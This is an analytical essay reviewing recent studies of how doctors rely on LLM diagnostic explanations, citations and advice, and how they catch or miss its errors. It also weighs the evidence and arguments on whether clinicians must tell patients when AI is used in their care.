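A doctor shown a heat map has to work out what a highlighted region means, whereas an LLM can give its reasons in sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting those reasons. Each of 101 American radiologists assessed 20 real cases from a teaching series in the New England Journal of Medicine, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists wrote their diagnosis in their own words.

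A control group worked without AI. The other radiologists were randomly assigned to see output from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, in one of three formats. One group saw an answer with little or no explanation. Another saw a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

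Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw a plain answer and 2.5 points for those who saw a list, and either could be due to chance. The reasoning group was also significantly more accurate than the plain-answer group, by 7.2 points.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right. For the lists, it counts a match with the first diagnosis.

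| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with lists. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who had read the full reasoning agreed with GPT-4 as often as those who had seen little more than its answer. The two groups differed most when GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was faulty, with the reasoning group agreeing more often. Reading the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept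 right answers, even when the reasoning was bad.

Part of the gain arose simply because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its own diagnoses more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases in that format, compared with 75% for the plain answers and 65% for the first diagnosis on the lists. If seeing a right diagnosis instead of a wrong one makes a radiologist 60 percentage points more likely to get that case right, the 5-point difference in GPT-4's accuracy would account for 3 of the 7.2 points that separated the reasoning group from the plain-answer group.

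The researchers checked this by looking only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant benefit from reasoning. They point out that this excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. When they used all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness, the reasoning group still did better. The smaller analysis may have missed a real effect. Researchers could settle the matter by writing a right and a wrong answer for each case and presenting both in every format.

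The high agreement with wrong lists also calls for caution. GPT-4 gave a wrong first diagnosis in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the plain format and four in the reasoning format. The percentages for wrong advice therefore rest on only a few cases, and the set of cases differs between formats. A match also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed GPT-4, because these radiologists didn't record their own answers before seeing the advice.

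People can make the same mistake as a machine without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. Diagnostic software ran during all of them but showed its suggestions only in some. When the software was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if the doctor could not. Doctors who could not see the suggestion can't have relied on it, so only the 17-point difference might be over-reliance, and that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors included a correct diagnosis among their answers in 74.6% of consultations with the software's help and 62.3%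 without. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

It is still plausible that lists could mislead doctors, because five named diagnoses can look like a complete set. Spitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the more options people see, the less they think about what is missing. But in three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list below a wrong one, so a doctor who considered only the listed diagnoses could still have chosen it.

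### Citations that seem to support the answer

Doctors can check a model's written reasoning only against their own knowledge, but a citation gives them a source outside the model. CORA, a system for dermatologists, finds passages in clinical guidelines and a textbook, passes them to an LLM, and shows the LLM's answer alongside the passages it used. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, has become a standard way to make medical chatbots more trustworthy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA on 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total.

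For each question, the physician chose an answer alone and then saw CORA's answer and its passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. They then kept or changed their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They kept 498 right answers, corrected 110 wrong ones, left 105 wrong ones uncorrected and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

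To see how the citations were related to this, Chanda and colleagues split two measures by whether the physician had judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer. The measures were RAIR (how often people who were wrong switched to right advice) and RSR (how often people who were right resisted wrong advice).

| Physician's rating of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer (RSR) |
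|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 93 (76.9%) | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 50 | 17 (34.0%) | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| All | 171 | 110 (64.3%) | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

Physicians accepted most advice, right or wrong, when they saw support for it, and rejected most of the right advice and nearly all the wrong advice when they saw none. They gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. Those 17 cases account for most of the 23 answers that went from right to wrong. The other six apparently changed even though CORA agreed with the physician's first answer.

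A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it discusses the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the fact that decides the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

Their experiment can't show that the citations caused the mistakes, because it didn't randomly assign physicians to see supportive passages and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians rated the passages after learning CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. Physicians who were guessing at first might also have found more support in the passages and changed their answers more readily. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and from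 79% to 100% for the 92% figure.

When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A doctor should therefore be more willing to follow CORA when its citations look good. It is harder to say whether she should reject its advice when they don't.

In this experiment, when either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, and the physician saw support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). When the physician saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 (67%). If all errors were equally bad, the physicians should have followed CORA in both situations under the rule for disagreement. The table compares what different policies would have achieved in these 219 disagreements.

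| Policy | Right answers out of 219 |
|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 48 (22%) |
| What the physicians did | 141 (64%) |
| Follow CORA only when a citation seems supportive | 146 (67%) |
| Always follow CORA | 171 (78%) |

So the physicians were not necessarily being unreasonable the 15 times they answered wrongly because a bad answer looked well supported. Trusting an answer that looks well supported is usually right. The physicians lost far more by rejecting correct advice, which they did 61 times, but they could not have known this because nobody had told them how accurate CORA was.

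Checking citations would help if the system were less accurate or the doctor more accurate. If CORA had been right in only 40% of the unsupported disagreements, physicians would have done best to follow it when they saw support and keep their own answer when they did not. Accuracy could easily be that low in practice, because the experiment used only questions for which CORA's search had found evidence it rated as sufficient, fewer than half of the full collection. CORA might be much less accurate on the rest.

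### Why more information can mean more agreement

The GPT-4 and CORA experiments don't separate the effect of the reasoning or citations from the effect of differences in the cases or the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the advice the same and randomly varying what people saw with it. Its 240 participants were members of the public judging whether used cars were overpriced, so the results may not carry over to clinicians. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 gave each participant a verdict on 16 cars and was correct for 75% of them.

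Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone, or all of these. Accuracy was 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict and 66.9% for those who saw everything. People who saw everything followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Because 75% of the verdicts were right, the first change added 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points to accuracy and the second removed 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 points, for a net gain of 5.1 points. Participants would have scored 75% by following every verdict.

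Participants took agreement between the system's two partial verdicts as confirmation. Those who saw that the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, while those who saw just the overall verdict rejected 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was no more accurate when its partial verdicts agreed. The same model had produced both, so it could easily make the same mistake twice. Showing the partial verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed, so participants did not take disagreement as a warning.

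Written explanations had a milder effect. They increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that people rejected barely changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Similarly, radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning accepted right answers somewhat more often and rejected wrong ones just as often.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that such explanations describe how the system reached its answer without adding evidence about the car. The same is true of explanations of a diagnosis. When a model makes a mistake, its explanation will tend to fit the mistake. In the radiology experiment, every wrong diagnosis in the reasoning format came with wrong reasoning, so a reader would have found no contradiction between the two. The doctor needs evidence the model did not generate, such as the scan or a passage in a guideline, and time to examine it.

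How hard it is to check AI advice depends on the task. Sánchez compares LLM advice with software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this might explain why, in an earlier trial with 50 doctors, access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores on difficult cases (76% with it, 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this hypothesis. It would also explain why CORA's physicians could use the relevant passages open in front of them to reject a mismatched answer but not a subtly wrong one.

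### Making doctors answer first

If people find advice hard to check once they have seen it, one remedy is to make them think before they see it. This is called cognitive forcing, and it usually requires users to record their own answer before seeing the system's. Mishra and colleagues note that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort from users.

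More recent evidence from medicine is discouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers describe them as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

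All the participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero in the last. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, which was another sign that something was wrong. The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall benefit, and in the last block participants who did so were less accurate (52.1%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (64.6%).

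Those who answered first remained as accurate at recognising heart sounds on their own, and from the second block on they were more accurate before seeing the advice than after. But they lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% made them doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

That was a reasonable response, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds alone and believes the system is right about 96%. By the formula for disagreement, she should think the system is right in 0.24/0.27, or 89%, of the cases where they differ. Thinking harder about each heart sound can't give her the more recent accuracy figure she needs.

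Her one clue was how often she disagreed with the system. When the system is 96% accurate, this doctor should expect to disagree with it in 27% of cases. If it starts getting every answer wrong, that rate will rise to 75%. Participants who answered first could see these disagreements, but only a third of them said they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, even when asked directly. Software could count the disagreements and warn the hospital when the rate rises. Sánchez proposes monitoring such rates as a safety indicator, though he adds that researchers still have to test whether it works. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system.

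The experiment was small, and most real systems don't fail by going from 90% to zero within 40 cases. But the CORA results support the same conclusion. Every physician in that experiment had to answer first, and they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

Doctors who answer first may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on earlier diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect if they came later. This may be because doctors defend an answer they have already committed to.

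Patients nevertheless seem to like doctors to make an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reports an experiment with written scenarios in which people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor worked in this order. Participants saw the order as protection against wrong advice, but it provided none in the heart-sound experiment.

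### Showing evidence before a recommendation

Another remedy is evaluative AI, in which the system presents the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. CORA could do this by showing passages relevant to each answer option without revealing its own choice. Physicians would then have to compare the passages with each other, whereas in CORA's actual design they judge whether the passages fit an answer already on the screen.

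People seem to want evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The workers could open the two documents the verdict was based on, and they rated these as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation. A fluent explanation can therefore draw people away from the evidence that would expose its mistakes, although workers did return to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether having them helped people reject wrong verdicts.

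Outside an experiment, many people won't open the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on at least one of an LLM's sources 22% to 28% of the time. CORA's physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so doctors who are free to ignore the citations may catch fewer errors.

Training is another option, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received LLM suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

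More promising remedies indicate to the doctor how reliable a particular answer is. According to Mishra and colleagues, methods that have helped people tell right advice from wrong include showing how likely an answer is to be correct and where the system tends to make mistakes. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems like CORA should warn the doctor when the search found only weak evidence, and should indicate whether a passage proves the answer or merely concerns the same subject. Both ideas depend on the system assessing its own evidence well. The experiment included only questions for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, and it was still wrong in about one decision in eight.

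Chanda and colleagues also describe an experiment that would test whether citations help physicians judge answers or only persuade them to accept them. Researchers would show physicians right and wrong answers, some with no passage and others with a passage that supports the answer, contradicts it or only shares its topic. If physicians rejected more wrong answers with contradicting passages than with none, citations would have worked as a safeguard. If they also accepted more wrong answers with passages that only shared the topic than with none, the researchers could measure how much such citations reduce that benefit.

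## Telling patients that AI was used: the Duke message study and the disputed duty

The doctors in these experiments knew that an AI system was advising them, but patients often don't know when AI is involved in their care. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 313 patients of a public hospital system in San Francisco. Fewer than half had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease or predict illness, but 92% wanted to know when their own care involved it. Only 5% of the patients contacted replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Even if the 92% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how patients react once a doctor tells them, or whether a doctor who says nothing does anything wrong.

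### The Duke messages

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals now use LLMs to draft the replies. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested how patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina react to these drafts. In late 2023 they sent surveys to the 2,511 members of Duke's patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded.

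Each participant received three imaginary exchanges over three weeks. They covered a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. For each topic, doctors wrote one reply and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote another. Doctors checked the AI's replies for accuracy and changed very little. The researchers randomly varied which reply a participant saw and whether a note credited it to the doctor, to AI or to nobody. The three topics, two authors and three kinds of note made 18 versions. Some of the notes were false, so a doctor's words could carry an AI label. This let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

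Participants preferred the AI's replies, possibly because they tended to be longer and more detailed. On five-point scales, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for the participant felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a label naming the doctor, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Participants were satisfied with 78% of the replies labelled as AI's, 82% of those labelled as the doctor's and 81% of those with no label. The researchers had expected patients to mind AI less for a prescription than for possible cancer, but found no significant difference.

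The effect of the label did not depend significantly on who had written the text, so the two effects can be roughly added. An AI-written reply labelled as such should score about 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. A hospital that switched to AI drafts and told its patients would therefore still please them slightly more than before, though slightly less than if it did not tell them.

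Cavalier and colleagues nevertheless favour disclosure. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where a message came from, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over patients. They also think the drop in satisfaction is too small to be a barrier. They consider it ethically reasonable to let each patient choose whether to hear about AI, but hard to put into practice.

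Their data suggest another reason for disclosure. Participants rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies credited to the doctor, perhaps because they assumed that a doctor had written them. If so, a hospital that doesn't disclose its use of AI leaves patients with a false belief about who wrote to them. That belief may matter to patients, since part of feeling cared for is thinking that somebody took the time to write.

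In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five possible notices. A third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. The notice is short, but it leaves out the term "AI" and names the doctor as the author. That would be fair if the doctor had written the message with some help, but misleading if, as in the experiment, a model had written it and a doctor had changed a few words. Some participants may have liked this notice because it included less information.

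The study also can't show whether patients relied on the replies sensibly. Every AI reply had passed a doctor's check, and participants might have been just as pleased with a long, kind message that contained a wrong dose. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Cavalier and colleagues expected the label's effect to shrink as patients got used to AI.

### Less trust, almost the same willingness

In the summer of 2024, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues asked 1,185 American adults about more serious decisions (*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 2026). Each person considered six, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or a colonoscopy. In two, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, in two from a doctor using a risk calculator (a simple formula based on facts such as age and smoking), and in two from a doctor using AI.

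Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Compared with a doctor using a risk calculator, the odds that a participant trusted rather than distrusted the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for a doctor with AI. For example, if 80% of the non-neutral answers expressed trust in the doctor with the calculator (odds of 4 to 1), about 84% would express trust in the doctor alone and 70% in the doctor with AI.

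Willingness to act on the recommendation varied much less. The odds ratios were 0.88 for a doctor alone and 0.84 for a doctor using AI, again compared with a doctor using a calculator. If 80% of those who had made up their minds would act on a recommendation from a doctor using a calculator, about 78% would act on one from a doctor alone and 77% on one from a doctor using AI.

People can sensibly trust a recommendation less and still follow it. In the earlier example, a biopsy was worth having if the chance of cancer was above 10%. A patient who lowers her estimate of that chance from 60% to 45% after learning about the AI should still have the biopsy. But participants only said what they would do in imaginary situations, and real patients may behave differently.

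The fall in trust is partly a reaction to how the survey described AI. At the start, participants read that a risk calculator can easily explain its predictions because it uses simple maths, whereas AI "cannot always explain the rules it used to make a prediction". They read nothing about which was more accurate. Of the three arrangements, a doctor with a calculator was the most popular for every condition except depression, and only 18% to 21% of participants preferred a doctor with AI. The order might have changed if they had read, for example, that the AI made fewer mistakes. Rossi and colleagues accept that their definitions probably influenced the results.

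The German experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found a similar gap between trust and willingness to follow advice. In the first experiment, 489 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor they had not met before. The doctor's AI highlighted features in pictures of the retina, and for some participants it also suggested a diagnosis. Those participants trusted the doctor's decisions less (an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 5.37) and rated the doctor as less trustworthy (4.93, compared with 5.40). They also felt more strongly that the doctor would overlook what was unique about them. Their willingness to follow the advice was 5.42, compared with 5.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

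A second experiment with 570 people found the same results, except when the doctor judged the pictures before seeing the AI's output. None of the scenarios mentioned what the AI concluded or whether the doctor agreed, so participants were reacting to how the doctor worked rather than to how good the result was.

### Doctors who say they use AI

These experiments leave open whether patients think less of a doctor simply for using AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought it came from a doctor working with AI rather than a doctor alone. In a later survey, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis,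 Reis and Kunde (2025) asked about the doctors themselves, distinguishing between AI used for diagnosis, treatment and administration.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) reviews such work and reports that both the public and other doctors see a physician who discloses AI use as less competent. In its own experiment, 1,030 people looked at invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people. But "I never use AI" is also a selling point, so the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from the appeal of that promise. Using an advertisement that didn't mention AI as the comparison would be closer to the choice a real doctor faces.

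The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Study | Comparison | Opinion of the doctor, message or advice | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | Message labelled as AI's or as the doctor's | Slightly less satisfied | Not measured |
| Reis and colleagues (2024) | Advice from a doctor with AI or a doctor alone | Less reliable, less empathetic | Lower |
| Rossi and colleagues | Doctor with AI or doctor alone | Less trust | About the same |
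| *Effects of Type and Timing* | AI that diagnoses or AI that highlights | Less trust | No significant difference |
| *AI-use penalties in primary care* | Doctor who uses AI or one who never does | Less warm, less competent | Lower |

Opinions fell in every comparison, but people's intentions did not always fall too. The drop in opinion may also be smaller when people know the doctor. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), most people said that learning their doctor used AI would not change their opinion of the doctor. Some would think better of a doctor who kept up with new tools, and those with long relationships relied on what they already knew about their doctor. Someone reading a stranger's advertisement has little other information to judge by. However, focus group participants may not predict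 their own reactions very well.

### What patients look for in a notice

Telling patients only that AI was used gives them very little information. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens when patients learn more. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits. The visits differed at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and what data it was trained on. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

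| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
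| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No such approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |
| Training data mostly from white, wealthy men | No information about the data | No significant change |

Every visit involved AI, so the results can't show whether people would rather avoid it altogether. They do show that people respond strongly to accuracy. Accuracy is the most important fact under the disagreement rule, but a notice that AI was used leaves it out.

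The last row is more worrying because people were no less likely to choose a system trained mostly on white, wealthy men than one they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst about the system with no information, or not seen why the data matter. Skin diseases can look different on dark skin, so a system trained mostly on pictures of light skin may fail on dark skin.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) found a similar pattern. Trust and willingness to use AI rose most when people learned that a health professional oversaw the device, that a regulator had approved it, that it performed well or that it added something to ordinary care. They cared less about how its makers had validated it, understandably, since few patients can judge a validation study. But a claim of high accuracy is only as reliable as the test behind it, so a company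 could raise trust by advertising an impressive figure from a poor test.

Patients also differ in how much they want to know. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Twenty-three were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 23 were unsure and five were unwilling. In interviews with 16 patients, some wanted more information so that they could take part in the decision, and others preferred to leave it to their doctor.

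### The argument from risk

Most ethicists who have written on the subject think doctors have a duty to tell patients when they use medical AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disagrees. He identifies four arguments for the duty and rejects all of them. He considers only software that advises a clinician, and he asks whether not telling patients is morally wrong, not whether telling them would be kind or prudent.

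The philosopher Maximilian Kiener is among those who argue for disclosure because of the risks. He argues that patients should be told about substantial dangers, and that medical AI brings at least three. An attacker could alter a scan so that the system misreads it. The system may do worse in a new hospital than in tests, or deteriorate over time. It may also be less accurate for some ethnic groups. Doctors may miss these failures because they can't see how the system reaches its answers, and because they become less watchful as they get used to it.

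Hatherley replies that the threat from attackers is exaggerated. He argues that attackers would mostly want to defraud insurers, that simple detectors catch most altered images, and that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has already harmed some patients. He thinks a hospital should fix unreliable systems, restrict them or stop using them, because warning the patient would leave the danger in place.

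Hatherley accuses his opponents of a double standard on bias, since doctors don't have to disclose their own racial or sexual prejudices. Kiener answers that opacity and reduced vigilance make biased software more dangerous. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who defends the Explanation View) add that training, colleagues and the threat of lawsuits restrain doctors more than they restrain software. Hatherley responds that experts often distrust algorithms and so may act on their own biases more readily than on a machine's. He adds that developers also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and gives the company behind COMPAS as an example.

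He is surely right that a warning is no substitute for withdrawing a bad system. But he relies on remedies that may not work. For example, he thinks heat maps can help clinicians notice when irrelevant information has influenced an output. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw heat maps were still misled by biased models.

Good systems also leave some risk, because a system could pass its tests and help most people while being much less accurate for a small group. If the hospital knows who is in that group, it can tell doctors to ignore the system for those patients, which leaves little to disclose. If nobody has tested the system on people like a particular patient, she has a reason to want to know that. The risk argument therefore supports a duty to disclose gaps in testing better than it supports a duty to announce every use of AI.

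### The right to refuse

Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. A patient can't use that right without knowing that AI is involved, so the right would imply a duty to disclose. The weak form of the right covers only decisions that AI makes entirely by itself, so the argument for disclosing advisory systems depends on the strong form, which covers any use of AI.

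They base the strong form on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. They count a concern as rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation fits scientific evidence and the judgement of informed people. For instance, a patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, and could refuse AI for that reason even if it was the most accurate option for her.

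Hatherley objects that such a right would cover far too much. Many Americans have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but this doesn't entitle them to treatment outside it. The right would also become impractical as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray machines, MRI scanners and heart monitors, because a hospital would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refused. Ploug and Holm suggest that these patients could instead demand less use of AI, but Hatherley thinks this weakens the reasoning behind the right.

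Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two kinds of request. A patient who says "don't put my records into that program" is asking the doctor not to do something. A patient who demands an equally good service without AI is asking the hospital to provide staff, time and equipment. Hatherley's objection about cost is strong against the second request but weak against the first, because a doctor can often leave a chatbot closed at little expense. However, the patient has to know about the chatbot before she can ask the doctor not to use it.

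Temsah and colleagues don't think patients may dictate every mental aid a doctor uses. They compare the use of AI to a trainee taking part in surgery, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing who is involved. If a patient objects to AI, the doctor should find out why, since she may object to a company receiving her data and not to the advice itself. The doctor should then explain which uses are avoidable and what she would lose by refusing them, and must not punish her with worse care than she could otherwise have had.

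Whether refusing the system reduces accuracy depends on the patient. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the system 85%, so a typical patient who refuses the system loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. But a patient from a group for which the system is only 60% accurate gains ten points by refusing, if the doctor would otherwise have deferred to it. Temsah and colleagues argue, without giving figures, that people underrepresented in testing may be rational to refuse.

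### What a reasonable patient needs to know

The materiality argument bases the duty to disclose on informed consent. Jessica Findley and colleagues, who defended the argument in 2020, proposed that a fact is probably material if learning it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their treatment decision. Since many people distrust AI, its use would probably pass that test.

Hatherley makes four objections. The first comes from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who points out that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without telling anyone. A focus group participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly asked whether surgeons need permission for the type of suture they use. Second, patients may react to things that should not matter. In a homophobic society, many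 might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this would not oblige him to disclose his sexuality. Third, Hatherley wrote that there was no evidence of aversion towards people who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. Finally, he regards such aversion as an irrational bias that a reasonable patient would not have.

The third objection no longer holds, because the experiments with advertisements and with advice from "human + AI" found the aversion that he said nobody had observed. The advice study appeared in July 2024, the same year as his article.

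It is less clear that the new data satisfy Findley's test, which concerns decisions about treatment. Rossi and colleagues found almost no difference in willingness between a doctor alone and a doctor with AI. People were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who advertised AI, but choosing a doctor is different from refusing a biopsy. No real patients gave or refused consent in these experiments. Researchers could tell only some patients about a system already in use and compare how many in each group accept the treatment, provided an ethics committee approved leaving the others uninformed.

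Even a large effect would not settle the matter, because Hatherley's second objection is sound. Materiality depends on a reasonable patient, and actual patients can be prejudiced, be misinformed or miss what is significant. Unrepresentative training data does not become immaterial for a patient with dark skin because some participants were indifferent to it.

Cohen's comparison works for some uses of AI and fails for others. A doctor who looks up a dose with an LLM and checks it against the official guidance is using the LLM much as she would use a textbook. But AI can also produce a recommendation about a particular patient or lead a surgeon to change her first opinion, which a lecture or a suture doesn't do. A drug company also paid for the Practice Fusion alerts, and a reasonable patient would want to know that when her doctor prescribed an opioid. These facts are material because they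 involve influence on the decision, doubtful accuracy or a conflict of interest, and the label "AI" is at best a rough sign that one of these may be present.

Hatherley's fourth objection is too quick to treat patients' caution about AI as irrational algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is irrational when someone rejects advice despite good evidence that it is better than the alternative. A patient who hears only that her doctor used AI has no such evidence. She doesn't know whether the system is accurate for people like her, whether the doctor checked it or who made it, so a reasonable patient might well be more cautious until she found out.

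Several authors therefore make the duty depend on the tool. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, uses two factors: the risk of physical harm from the tool, and how far the patient can act on the information. Tools that score high on both require consent. A program that ranks cancer treatments would seem to require it, since a mistake could kill the patient and she can choose another treatment. Software built into the only heart monitor on an ambulance would not, because the patient has no alternative.

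Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* rejects the premises of this framework and compares it with privacy law, where relying on consent has also failed. The comparison fits long notices that patients sign without reading, but it is a weaker objection to a doctor mentioning, in conversation, one fact that could change the patient's mind.

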